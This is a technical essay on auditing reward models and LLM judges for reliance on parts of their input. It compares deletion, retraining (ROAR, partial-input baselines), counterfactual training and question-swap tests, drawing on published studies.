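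Other results don't show that any replacement is always safe. For image models that process a picture as patches, *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* found that dropping the unwanted patches greatly reduces the bias, but removing tokens from text was not among the best methods for BERT or RoBERTa. Sridhar and colleagues found that replacement methods performed inconsistently across medical datasets. They also tested XGBoost, a decision-tree method designed to accept missing values, and found that its built-in support for them made the bias worse on two datasets.

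### Is accuracy a fair measure of strangeness?

Hase and colleagues used accuracy as a proxy for how far an input lies from the training distribution. Plausible filler from a language model did worst by this measure, which casts some doubt on the approach, since such text should look more natural than a row of placeholders.

This is probably because filler changes the meaning. If "gripping" is removed from "a gripping film", BERT may replace it with "dull". The classifier then predicts "negative", which is right for the sentence it received but wrong by the original label, so accuracy falls even though the input is ordinary. Slicing words out can have a similar effect, since "not bad" without "not" becomes "bad". A mask token at least indicates that a word is missing.

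The words a model uses to fill the gaps may also be unusual. BERT learned to fill in about 15% of the words in a text, so a text missing 80% of them is off-distribution for BERT itself. In *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021) argue that a generated filling in an image can look plausible without belonging to the original distribution. They also doubt that filling a gap removes what was there.

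Accuracy is therefore a reasonable proxy for comparing mask tokens, attention masks and zero vectors, which remove words without adding any, but a poor one for comparing those methods with filler, which adds words. The same caution applies when an auditor asks a language model to write a substitute question, because the substitute also adds information.

A more direct approach is to examine the model's internal values. In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) recorded these values in RoBERTa for a set of reference examples, then tested whether the values for a masked input could plausibly come from the same distribution. Across 16 datasets, masked inputs passed consistently only when the model had also been trained on masked text. Passing doesn't prove that an input is ordinary, because a statistical test can only reject that assumption. The test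 can also raise false alarms. It flagged some fully masked inputs on which the model's accuracy looked normal, probably because the reference set contained few like them.

Madsen and colleagues also used a simpler check in which they masked every token, leaving only the length of the text. It then makes sense to always predict the most common class. Models with ordinary training did worse than that, so missing information cannot fully explain their errors.

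A similar check works for evaluators whose score estimates the probability of correctness. Over a representative set of questions and solutions,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[P(\text{correct}\mid y)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[P(\text{correct}\mid x,y)\big],$$

since both sides equal the share of solutions that are correct. An ideal evaluator that loses the question becomes less certain about individual solutions, but its average score stays put. If the average falls from 0.70 to 0.45, the evaluator is reacting to the blank in a way that lost information does not justify. This would expose Skimmer. It could easily miss Checker, whose average barely moves if almost every solution in the set fits its question. The check also makes no sense for a Bradley-Terry model, because training leaves the overall level of its scores undetermined.

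Sridhar and colleagues measure the bias in a related way, by comparing how often the model predicts each class before and after the removal. But counting predictions instead of averaging probabilities can mislead. Suppose 70% of solutions are correct and the remaining input gives no clue as to which. The best guess for each one is "correct", so the share of "correct" verdicts rises from 70% to 100% even though the model is making the best predictions it can from that input.

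### When the evaluator is a general-purpose judge

It is less clear that a missing question is off-distribution for a judge. Outsiders usually can't inspect a judge's training data, but a general language model's data certainly includes forum replies without the original post, answer keys without the exam paper and many other fragments. A solution by itself is ordinary text, though a grading prompt with nothing after the word "Question" is probably rarer.

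A judge may also draw conclusions from the gap a deletion leaves. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, note that chat models often refuse to give a definite answer when crucial information is missing. They replaced words with "[REDACTED]" because cutting them out can leave ungrammatical text. The prompt warned that the text might contain redactions and allowed "unknown" as an answer. They checked with Llama 2 70B that the warning hardly affected accuracy on unaltered text. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same marker, also to preserve the grammar.

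The "unknown" option matters a great deal for evaluators because a judge that must give a number from 1 to 10 cannot report that it is unable to tell. If it gives a 4 to a solution shown without its question, the solution may be poor, or the judge may be unable to assess it. Skimmer's entire drop of 0.40 could come from this inability. Telling the judge that part of the input is missing changes the test, though, because the auditor then learns how the judge behaves when it knows about the gap.

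The easiest way to find out how much the replacement affects the score is to try several. The auditor can leave the field empty, insert a redaction marker, state that the question is unavailable, or use a generic instruction as Modrzejewski and Radzikowski did. The original question is missing each time, so a large spread in the scores must come from the replacements. The auditor could also compare the altered prompts with a log of real grading requests, using a test like the one for RoBERTa. This measures how far a prompt lies from what the judge normally receives, which is more useful to an audit than its distance from an unknown training set. Qiu and colleagues score each altered image between 0 and 1 for how ordinary it is, then give the strange ones less weight. This limits how much strange inputs distort the result, but it cannot show what the model would have done with ordinary ones.

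Deletion also shortens the prompt and moves the solution closer to the start. *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2024) identifies separating such effects from the effect of the content as one of the field's major challenges.

Removing the question can even make a judge more accurate. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), a study from the company Hosho, a judge looked for false answers to factual questions. Removing the question raised its balanced accuracy by 0.145. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of false answers flagged and the share of correct answers passed, so 0.5 is chance. The judge wrongly flagged 54% of correct answers when it had the question, but only 20% when it had just the answer. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the question led the judge to form its own answer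 and reject anything different, but they can't be sure because the two prompts also differed in wording. If they are right, this judge relied heavily on the question, and an auditor who expected deletion to reduce accuracy would have missed that reliance.

### Subtracting the reaction to the blank

An auditor can cancel part of the confound by comparing two deletions instead of interpreting one alone. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) does this to test methods that pick out important parts of a language model's weights. It compares the damage from zeroing the supposedly most important rows of weights with the damage from zeroing an equal number of supposedly unimportant rows. Any general disruption from zeroing rows affects both results. When the rows were chosen at random, the difference was near zero or negative, as it should be if the procedure does not create a signal by itself.

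For an evaluator, the natural comparison is between a correct solution $y_+$ and a solution $y_-$ that misreads the question but contains no other error:

$$D=\big[r_\theta(x,y_+)-r_\theta(\varnothing,y_+)\big]-\big[r_\theta(x,y_-)-r_\theta(\varnothing,y_-)\big].$$

When the question is deleted, Skimmer's score for both solutions falls from 0.95 to 0.55, so $D = 0.40 - 0.40 = 0$. Checker's score for the correct solution falls from 0.95 to 0.90, but its score for the misreading rises from 0.05 to 0.90, so $D = 0.05 + 0.85 = 0.90$. The comparison ranks the two evaluators correctly without a swap, but it requires solutions that misread the question, which are scarce in most test sets.

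Kumar and colleagues report figures for news summaries that allow this kind of comparison on a real judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Given the source article, it flagged 84% of the sentences that contained an error and 31% of the accurate ones. Without the article, it flagged 93% and 80%. Removing the article therefore raised the flag rate by 49 points for accurate sentences and 9 points for erroneous ones. The 49 points alone would exaggerate the judge's use of the article, since some of that increase reflects a general rise in severity. Subtracting the 9-point increase for erroneous sentences leaves 40 points.

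Even this figure may be too high, because the flag rate for erroneous sentences could rise by at most 16 points. On a log-odds scale, which has no ceiling, the two increases are 2.2 and 0.9, so a clear difference remains. Balanced accuracy includes the same subtraction, apart from a factor of two, so it is a safer summary than the average change in score.

The subtraction works only to the extent that the blank shifts both scores by the same amount. Sridhar and colleagues offer some support for this assumption. They left the model unchanged and fitted a simple linear correction to its outputs, so that predictions on inputs with gaps resembled those on complete inputs. The correction reduced the bias caused by gaps in images, text and tables, often by more than more demanding methods did, and they conclude that this bias is often superficial. Their result suggests much of the reaction to a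 gap is a regular shift, although they warn that the bias may be harder to correct in some kinds of model. An auditor should be wary of using the correction itself, because it aims to restore the original predictions and could also remove part of a genuine effect.

### When deletion is the right test

A developer doesn't need to separate reliance from distribution shift if the evaluator will be used without the deleted part. Inputs missing that part are then normal, and the developer needs to know how well the evaluator handles them. Nobody plans to run a mathematical reward model without the question, but judges often work without a reference answer, the grading rules or the source material.

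*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) withheld two such parts from AI judges of Thai bar-exam essays. Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro graded 15 answers. With everything available, their agreement was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. It fell to 0.57 without the official grading regulation and to 0.47 without the model answer. Rerunning the full test gave values between 0.76 and 0.82, so random variation between runs is unlikely to explain drops this large.

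However, the drop was in agreement, not accuracy. Three judges can agree on a wrong mark, and three human examiners with all the materials reached an agreement of only 0.36, mainly because they disagreed about one question for which the regulation gives no clear rule. Fifteen answers to three questions are also a small sample for comparing the regulation with the model answer. A law school without model answers can still learn from the study that its judges would probably disagree more, but not how closely the judges follow a model answer when they have one.

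Kumar and colleagues measured accuracy instead. They tested three judges on 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. The judges' balanced accuracy was 0.565 to 0.587 without the document and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, yet no judge without the document came close to the weakest judge that had it. This is the relevant comparison for a team deciding whether to pay for a better judge or supply the source, however much of the gap comes from an unfamiliar prompt. The measurements deserve more trust than the theory behind them, because the researchers wrote down their predictions in advance and only 32 of the 81 they tested met their targets.

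A part's value also depends on what else the judge receives. On the news summaries, adding the article raised balanced accuracy from 0.565 to 0.769. When the judge already had a human-written reference summary, adding the article raised it only from 0.552 to 0.618. The judge seems to have relied on the reference and flagged accurate sentences that the reference did not cover. On factual questions with a single right answer, the reference helped, and the judge did better with it (0.919) than with the background text (0.852). A deletion test therefore has to use the same combination of inputs as the finished system.

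To deal with such combinations, Kumar and colleagues ran a further test on 166 answers with every combination of question, source and explicit requirements. They averaged each part's contribution over all possible orders of adding the parts. The source accounted for the whole gain in errors found, the requirements did most to prevent false alarms, and the question helped with neither. This is compatible with the question's importance in mathematics, because these answers came from systems that had retrieved passages and were supposed to stick to them, and the human annotators had marked departures from the passages as errors.

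Deleting part of a judge's input can do more harm when another model acts on the judge's complaints. In one experiment, a model revised its own responses using a judge's feedback, and a program checked whether they met requirements such as length and format. The responses met 84% of the requirements before revision. This fell to 70% when the judge had only the response, but rose to 87% when the model was simply told to revise, without feedback. A judge in a real product would normally have the user's request, so this experiment withheld more than most deployments would. In a follow-up on 300 responses, Kumar and colleagues therefore gave the judge the request and hid only the requirements, as if a developer had put them in a separate system prompt. Revising with this judge's feedback still lowered the pass rate by 8 points, compared with 12 for the judge that had only the response.

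## Retraining on reduced inputs

An evaluator that was not trained on blank questions may respond to them unpredictably, so one remedy is to include them in training. Some researchers train a new model on reduced inputs and measure how well it predicts the labels. Others continue training the evaluator itself on inputs with parts missing. Both approaches make reduced inputs less unfamiliar to the model, but the auditor is then testing a different model from the one in use.

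### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues designed a procedure called remove-and-retrain, or ROAR, to compare importance methods, which estimate how much each part of an input matters to a trained model. For images it works like this:

1. Train a classifier on the original images.
2. Use an importance method to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
3. Replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of each image's pixels with the average colour.
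4. Train five new classifiers from scratch on the altered training images.
5. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images.

If the importance method picked out the pixels that carry information about the label, the new classifiers should do badly. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 importance methods on three image collections, building 540 altered datasets. As controls, they also removed pixels at random and with a simple edge filter, neither of which uses the trained classifier. The table shows some of the results for ImageNet with 90% of the pixels removed.

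| How the removed pixels were chosen | Accuracy after retraining (%) |
|---|---|
| At random | 63.53 |
| Edge filter | 65.94 |
| Gradients | 66.75 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, applied to gradients | 11.09 |
| VarGrad, applied to gradients | 10.41 |

A gradient measures how much the output changes when a pixel changes slightly, and the next two methods in the table refine that idea. All three picked pixels that were less informative than randomly chosen ones. They had seemed to work before retraining because removing the pixels they picked quickly lowered the original classifier's accuracy. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine the gradients from 15 noisy copies of an image, did far better than random selection.

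Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the classifiers they test in step 5 are not the one that produced the rankings in step 2. They argue that a drop in accuracy still makes it very likely that the removed pixels informed the original classifier. This is plausible for ROAR because the importance method used the original classifier to choose the pixels.

When an audit deletes the question from every example and retrains, the auditor chooses what to delete, and the deployed evaluator plays no part in any step. If two evaluators, Checker and Skimmer, came from the same training data, remove-and-retrain would give exactly the same result for both, even though Checker compares solutions with questions and Skimmer ignores the questions' content.

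### Redundancy, leaks and the shape of the gap

The other standing objection to ROAR is that it makes redundant features look unimportant. If two parts of the input carry the same information and the auditor removes one, the retrained model learns to use the other. Hooker and colleagues accept this and suggest removing more and more of the input until accuracy drops sharply.

*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) proposed a more targeted fix. In the film review "The movie is great. I really liked it.", a model may rely on "great", but once that word is gone, a retrained model can get the sentiment from "liked". Recursive ROAR masks the top-ranked tenth of the words, retrains, ranks the remaining words using the new model, and masks again. "Liked" should then rank near the top. On long, highly repetitive hospital records, gradients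 passed the test only with this recursive version.

Recursion would be less helpful with the cookie solution. With the question gone, a retrained evaluator would get its numbers from the steps. Removing those numbers would finally reduce its accuracy, but it would also remove the arithmetic the evaluator was supposed to check, so the auditor couldn't tell which loss mattered, that of the arithmetic or that of the evaluator's copy of the question.

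Madsen and colleagues state that retraining evaluates an architecture, not a specific trained model. Their results also vary widely by architecture. They scored importance methods on a scale where 0 matches random removal and 100 is the best possible. On SNLI, integrated gradients scored 56.7 with RoBERTa and −13.9 with an LSTM, an older type of network. A finding about one family of evaluators may therefore not apply to another.

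Retraining can also create new clues. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, imagine a classifier that must say whether an object is on the left or right of a picture. A good importance method selects the object's pixels, so the gap appears on the left in some pictures and on the right in others. A retrained classifier can then get every answer right from the position of the gap, and the good method looks useless. Rong and colleagues separate the two sources of information with an identity:

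$$I(x';C)=I(C;x'\mid M)+I(C;M)-I(C;M\mid x').$$

Here $C$ is the label, $M$ is the mask that marks the removed parts, $x'$ is the altered input, and $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining content, which is what the auditor wants. The second is the information the mask alone provides about the label, and the third offsets it to the extent that the altered input hides the mask.

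Deleting the question from every example applies the same mask each time, so the mask carries no information about the label and the last two terms are zero. Deleting steps selectively is riskier. If an auditor deletes every step that a process reward model scored below 0.5, wrong solutions will have more gaps than right ones, and a retrained evaluator can do well by counting gaps.

Rong and colleagues propose ROAD, a method that fills the gaps in the input with noisy estimates to hide which parts were removed. They found that skipping retraining then changed the results little and saved up to 99% of the computation.

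However, Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, show that a method can score better on both ROAR and ROAD without carrying more information about the classifier. They blurred the importance maps before choosing which pixels to remove. Blurring uses neither the classifier nor the image, so it can't add information about the classifier. Yet one type of blur improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78.

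The likely reason is that blurred maps remove solid patches. On a set of bird photographs, removing a random half of the pixels left a retrained classifier with 70.99% accuracy, while removing a random rectangle of the same area left it with 28.15%. The classifier can use neighbouring pixels to fill in scattered missing ones, but not a missing wing. Hooker and colleagues noticed that their two best-performing methods seemed to remove whole objects, so some of the advantage in the table may come from the shape of the removed areas. In text, a retrained evaluator can often guess 60 words missing from scattered places in a solution, but it can't guess a missing 60-word question unless the solution repeats it. A larger loss from deleting the question would therefore not prove that evaluators rely more on the question than on those 60 words.

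### Partial-input baselines

When the auditor removes the same part from every example, remove-and-retrain becomes a partial-input baseline. The auditor reduces every training and test example to the chosen part, trains a new model from scratch, and tests it on the reduced test examples, as Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) describe in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*. The result shows how well the remaining part predicts the label, at least for that kind of model.

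The edited SNLI premises showed that a full-input model can use the rest of the input even when a partial-input baseline scores well. Srikanth and Rudinger found the same on a related task, in which an extra sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely. A model that received only the extra sentence reached 65% accuracy, and the full-input model reached 82%. The full-input model also got 75% to 76% of 300 edited examples right. A simpler model that counts words and short phrases got only 16% of the SNLI edits and 24% of these right, so surface vocabulary doesn't explain the full-input model's success.

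Srikanth and Rudinger write that the full-input models were consistently above 70% on edited examples, but this leaves out the 42% accuracy on SNLI edits from neutral to entailment. That is 21 correct answers out of 50, with a 95% margin of error of about 14 points, so it may be no better than guessing among three labels.

Still, a partial-input baseline can be evidence that the full-input model uses the part that was removed. A model whose output depends only on the hypothesis can't be more accurate than the best possible hypothesis-only model. If the best possible accuracy on SNLI is near the 70% of Srikanth and Rudinger's baseline, their full-input model, at 91%, must be using the premise somehow. But the trained baseline may be less accurate than the best possible one, which weakens this inference.

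A dataset can contain a shortcut that models trained on partial inputs miss, as Feng and colleagues demonstrate. They made an artificial version of SNLI with one code word in the premise and another in the hypothesis. Each code word can appear with any of the three labels, but the two together determine the label. A model trained on only the premise or only the hypothesis can do no better than chance, while a full-input model can label every example correctly without understanding either sentence.

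Feng and colleagues then found a milder version of this in the real data. Their hypothesis-only model got 70.10% right. Adding just the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6% and solved 15% of the examples the hypothesis-only model had missed. In one of these, the hypothesis says that a boy is crying and the noun is "camera". That noun alone doesn't imply a contradiction, but children near cameras in SNLI tend to be smiling.

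A mathematical evaluator could use a similar shortcut, checking only that the numbers in the solution also appear in the question. It would beat any solution-only baseline, and it would detect if someone swapped in the milk problem or changed 16 people to 8. But it would still pass a solution that used the right numbers in the wrong way, such as one that took "two dozen" to be the total when Beth baked two dozen per batch.

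### An audit of emotion judges

Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance*, applied this approach to evaluators. In the EmoPrefer benchmark, a judge receives a video and two written descriptions of the emotions in it, and must predict which description a person preferred. Yang and colleagues trained a simple logistic regression using only the lengths of the descriptions and the names of the AI systems that wrote them. On 1,625 pairs, it scored 65.8 on weighted F1, where guessing gives about 50. A 7-billion-parameter judge trained on the text scored 66.5, and one trained on text, video and sound scored 66.8.

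The judges don't receive the names of the systems, but writing style is enough to identify them. A classifier using word frequencies identified the right system out of seven 99.5% of the time. The systems' win rates range from 32% to 79%, and picking the system with the higher win rate matches the human choice on 66% of pairs.

The results so far describe the data. To learn about the judges, Yang and colleagues looked at the 552 pairs where the person preferred the description from the less popular system. The trained judges chose the more popular system's description in 63% to 80% of these pairs. A judge that had not been trained on these labels did so in 64%.

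This is better evidence of a shortcut than the matching scores, but how the pairs were selected is a problem. Only one person labeled each pair, and choosing pairs where the label goes against the usual winner also selects for mistaken labels. If annotators err at random on 20% of pairs, about 45% of the 552 labels would be wrong, and a perfect judge would side with the usual winner that often. If they err on 30%, the figure would be 79%, near the top of the range for the real judges. The benchmark has no second set of labels for these pairs to show which error rate is closer to the truth. Yang and colleagues recommend using several annotators.

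The comparison between judges with and without video doesn't have this selection problem. The text judge is itself a partial-input baseline, and it did as well as the judge with video, both overall and on pairs of similar length, so the video added no detectable accuracy for these models. The judges with video may still have used it, since they scored 27 to 31 on the 552 pairs, compared with 20 for the text judge, though they also started from a different base model. The audit does show that a high score on this benchmark is no evidence that a judge checked the descriptions against the video.

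### Building a solution-only reward model

For a mathematical reward model, the equivalent baseline receives solutions without their questions. The auditor deletes every question from the original training data and trains from the same base model with the same settings. Several runs with different random seeds show how much the results vary by chance. The auditor also needs to train a second model in the same way on the full inputs, because a commercial evaluator may differ from the baseline in training data or size as well as in access to questions.

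All solutions to one question should go into either the training set or the test set. Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100 solutions per problem, so if the solutions to the problem about Beth's cookies were split between the two sets, the baseline could learn in training that they should end in 6 and do well on the test set by remembering that answer.

Overall accuracy can also mislead because solutions to easy problems are more often correct. The full-input twin could beat the baseline by using the question to judge difficulty, without comparing the question with the solution. A fairer measure is how often a model scores a correct solution above an incorrect one to the same question, since difficulty is then the same for both. This measure also suits Bradley-Terry models, whose scores are comparable only within a question.

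With cross-entropy as the loss, the comparison has a neat interpretation. If both models were ideal, the baseline's average loss minus the twin's would equal

$$H(z\mid y)-H(z\mid x,y)=I(z;x\mid y),$$

where $z$ is the label, $x$ the question and $y$ the solution, and $H$ is the uncertainty about the label that remains. The difference is the information that the question adds once the solution is known. Real models only approximate it, and difficulty counts towards it too.

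Accuracy can also hide rare misreadings, as an average score change can. If 3% of solutions are based on a misreading of the question but contain no calculation errors, a solution-only model could be 97% accurate and still miss all of them, so the auditor should report those cases separately.

A small gap means that the training data did little to reward the evaluator for comparing solutions with questions. This is a warning about the data, and Srikanth and Rudinger call such baselines "agnostic warning signs". A large gap in the within-question comparison means that the twin uses the question for more than estimating difficulty. Neither result proves what the deployed evaluator does. But if that evaluator also clearly beats the baseline on the same comparison, it must use the question in some way.

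The baseline can also help find good test cases for the deployed evaluator. Solutions that the baseline confidently accepts but that are wrong according to the answer key should include many misreadings. Solutions that it rejects but that are labelled correct are less useful, because they may have reached the right final answer through faulty reasoning, the labelling flaw that Cobbe and colleagues pointed out. As with the emotion judges, disagreement with a label sometimes means the label is wrong, so someone should read the cases before using them.

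### Training the evaluator to handle altered inputs

A developer can train the evaluator on inputs with gaps and use that version, instead of training a separate baseline. Hase and colleagues call this counterfactual training. For every example in a training batch, they add a copy with the same label that keeps only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words, chosen at random. Across six text datasets, this lowered accuracy on normal inputs by an average of 0.7 points. It raised accuracy on inputs with missing words by up to 22.9 points.

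Counterfactual training also changed the apparent importance of words. Hase and colleagues measured how far a model's confidence falls when the words that seem most important are removed. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, it fell 55.8 points for ordinary models and 31.6 for models with counterfactual training, with the same random search used to pick the words. They attribute such differences to ordinary models being unfamiliar with the gaps. That probably explains much of the difference, but the models with counterfactual training may also have learned to spread their reliance over more words, and the two effects are hard to separate.

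The loss of 0.7 points could matter more for an evaluator than it seems. If only 3% of solutions are based on a misreading of the question, an evaluator could miss nearly a quarter of them and lose no more than 0.7 points overall. Hase and colleagues also never removed the query when they tested importance methods on datasets that pair a query with a document, because the query specifies what the model should do with the document. The question plays a similar role for a reward model. Their results therefore provide little evidence about how training with blank questions would affect an evaluator.

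*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar idea but fine-tunes a copy of the model instead of the original. The copy trains on inputs with random gaps up to a set size, and the test never removes more than that. Because the gaps in training are random, the copy can't learn to infer labels from their shape, as a model can in ROAR. *GInX-Eval* (Amara, El-Assady and Ying, 2023) is a different compromise that fine-tunes the trained model on inputs with the supposedly important parts removed. In its tests on graphs such as molecules, many popular importance methods did no better than chance.

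To test F-Fidelity, Zheng and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to an importance map, so they knew the correct order of the resulting maps from best to worst. This assumes that the original map was good. On one set of photographs, with maps from Grad-CAM, they compared each test's ranking with the correct order on a scale where −1 is perfect and +1 is exactly backwards. Plain deletion scored 0.81, ROAR 0.99 and F-Fidelity −0.60. On film-review sentences, however, plain deletion and F-Fidelity both scored −1.00, so the advantage may be smaller for text. An auditor of reward models would need to fine-tune on examples with the whole question removed, because training on text with random gaps doesn't make the model familiar with an empty question field.

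Other developers train with mismatched text instead of gaps. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, start from the observation that both responses in a normal training pair address the prompt. A reward model can therefore learn to prefer long or well-formatted responses without learning to use the prompt. They add pairs that include responses to other prompts, and label them by two rules:

- If only one response belongs to the prompt, it wins.
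- If neither does, the result is a tie.

The second rule targets a problem Mao and colleagues found, in which a reward model's preference between two responses hardly changed when a random prompt replaced the original. Liu and colleagues kept the added pairs that their first reward model misjudged by a clear margin. This increased the training set from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million. They then compared the two models on RewardBench.

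| Training | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 97.77 | 51.54 | 78.54 | 94.58 | 80.61 |
| With mismatched responses | 96.51 | 65.57 | 83.90 | 90.62 | 84.15 |

The new model also picked better answers. When each model chose the best of 64 responses, the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 was 62.8% for the new model and 40.5% for the old one. The tied pairs seem to have contributed little, since a language model trained with the new rewards did about as well without them.

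The four-point drop in reasoning is a concern for mathematical evaluators. Liu and colleagues suggest that irrelevant cues affect maths and code less in the first place. The labelling rules may also be too coarse for these subjects. A response about milk sales should lose to one about cookies, but a model can learn that from the topic alone. A solution that misreads Beth's question is still a response to her prompt, so under the rules it beats any response to a different prompt. The model can learn to notice such an error only from the original pairs.

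This training also makes a swap test less informative. A model trained on thousands of mismatched responses should score them low, so a large swap effect may show only that it learned to recognise a change of topic. Changing 16 people to 8 would be a better test.

### The old evaluator and the new one

Training an evaluator on blank questions means they are no longer off-distribution, so a deletion test on that evaluator is easier to interpret. A developer who can retrain can deploy the new evaluator and audit it directly. It is a problem, however, if the auditor treats the new evaluator's results as evidence about an older one that is already deployed.

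A copy of Skimmer fine-tuned on solutions with and without questions should, as intended, stop marking solutions down because the question is missing. But if the training data include enough solutions that misread the question, the copy may also learn to compare solutions with questions. An audit of the copy would then find that it relies on the question, while the deployed Skimmer still doesn't. Conversely, a copy of Checker might learn to rely more on the solution, because half of its new examples have no question.

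The auditor could try to rule this out by checking that the two models agree, both on ordinary solutions and when the question changes but the solution stays the same. Agreement on ordinary solutions isn't enough, because Checker and Skimmer agree on every solution that fits its question. But the second check requires testing the deployed evaluator on changed questions, and those scores already measure its reliance on the question, so the auditor doesn't need the copy.

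## Exchanging the question for another one

An auditor can avoid both retraining and blanks by replacing the question with one from another example, as Xu and colleagues did when they shuffled questions. The input is then complete and in the usual format. The auditor also knows roughly what the score should be, which is hard to say for a solution with no question.

### The Counterfactual Attentiveness Test

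In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar and colleagues turned the swap into a standard test for models whose input has two parts, such as a premise and a hypothesis. They rejected plain deletion because it mixes reliance with distribution shift. Their Counterfactual Attentiveness Test works like this:

1. Run the model on every example and keep those where it finds a relationship between the two parts, such as entailment or contradiction.
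2. Replace one part, say the premise, with the premise of a random example from the same dataset.
3. Run the model again and check whether its answer changes.
4. Do this with five replacements for each example and report the average share of answers that change.

Step 1 is needed because two unrelated sentences should get the answer "neutral". If the model had already answered "neutral", it would be right to keep that answer after the swap, and the auditor would learn nothing. Similarly, with a mathematical evaluator, a solution that already scores near zero can't lose much when the question changes, so an auditor should begin with solutions the evaluator accepts.

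The test also assumes that the swap changes the right answer. Elazar and colleagues checked 50 swapped pairs by hand in each of ten datasets, and the assumption held for 92% to 100% of the pairs, depending on the dataset. The lowest figure came from a set of questions about photographs, where the answer to a yes-or-no question can be "no" for both the old and new pictures. They dropped SNLI because "neutral" was the right label for only 70% of its swapped pairs. Its premises are photo captions, so a premise and a hypothesis from different examples often both mention "a man". SNLI's annotators assumed that such sentences describe the same man.

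Even in mathematics, a solution's final answer can still be correct after the question is swapped. The cookie solution ends in 6, as do the solutions to many other grade-school problems. If the milk problem's answer were also 6, an evaluator trained only on final answers would be right, by the standard of its training labels, to accept the cookie solution. Everyday requests constrain the response even less, since one poem may satisfy several prompts. An auditor should therefore read a sample of the swapped pairs before trusting the results.

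Elazar and colleagues found that the results depended heavily on the data. Models trained on RTE, a small entailment dataset, changed 97% to 100% of their answers after a swap, while models trained on the much larger MNLI changed only 47% to 82%. Partial-input baselines predicted these rates poorly. On three reading-comprehension datasets, the baselines scored 32 to 71 points higher than always giving the most common answer, yet models with the full input changed more than 95% of their answers.

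GPT-3 changed 93% of its MNLI answers after a swap when its prompt had no worked examples, but only 62% when the prompt had three sets of examples, even though its accuracy on the ordinary test was higher with them. If judges behave the same way, adding graded examples to a judge's prompt, as developers often do, could bring its grades closer to human grades while making it less responsive to the question.

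This test is easier to do well on than it may seem. When Elazar and colleagues added random swaps to the training data of one model, T5-large, the share of changed answers rose from 71.5% to 99.7%, while its ordinary accuracy stayed at 89.3%. They also warn that a model can pass by checking whether the two parts share words, because randomly paired texts seldom do.

### Ordinary parts in an unusual pair

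Swapping the question doesn't get rid of distribution shift. The milk question and the cookie solution are each ordinary, but the evaluator has probably never received them together. An auditor could reduce the shift by choosing questions that suit the solution, but this can hide the reliance the audit is meant to find.

An artificial example makes the trade-off exact. Every input has two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, which are always equal and are 0 or 1 equally often. One model outputs $x_1$, another outputs $x_2$, and a third outputs their average, so all three give the same output on every real input. We then replace $x_1$ in the input (1, 1), for which all three output 1.

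A conditional replacement comes from the values that $x_1$ takes when $x_2$ is 1. The only such value is 1, so nothing changes. An independent replacement ignores $x_2$, so it is 0 half the time. The table gives the average drop in output.

| Model | Conditional replacement of $x_1$ | Independent replacement of $x_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs $x_1$ | 0 | 0.5 |
| Outputs $x_2$ | 0 | 0 |
| Outputs the average | 0 | 0.25 |

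Conditional replacement shows no effect even for the model that uses only $x_1$. Independent replacement separates the three models correctly, but all of its information comes from the input (0, 1), which never occurs.

Whether that is a problem depends on what the auditor wants to know. Which feature a model uses has no practical consequences if the features will always agree, but it matters a great deal if they might stop agreeing.

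Researchers have argued about this choice for years in work on Shapley values, which divide a model's output among its features by averaging each feature's contribution over every order of adding them. The features not yet added need stand-in values, which can come from either kind of draw. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that neither kind is right in general. Independent draws, which this literature calls interventional, are "true to the model" because, as *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) explains, they give credit only to features the model uses. Conditional draws are "true to the data" because they preserve the correlations between features.

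In the example, each model's output of 1 is 0.5 above its average, and the Shapley values divide that 0.5 between the features. With independent draws, $x_1$ gets 0.5 and $x_2$ gets 0 in the model that outputs $x_1$. With conditional draws, each feature gets 0.25 in all three models, so $x_2$ gets half the credit even in the model that doesn't use it.

Janzing and colleagues favour independent draws. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, however, Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer conditional draws for managing risk, because independent draws test the model at points that real data never reach and can give implausibly large credit to strongly correlated features. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) points out a practical drawback of conditional draws, which is that it is difficult to estimate how each feature depends on the others.

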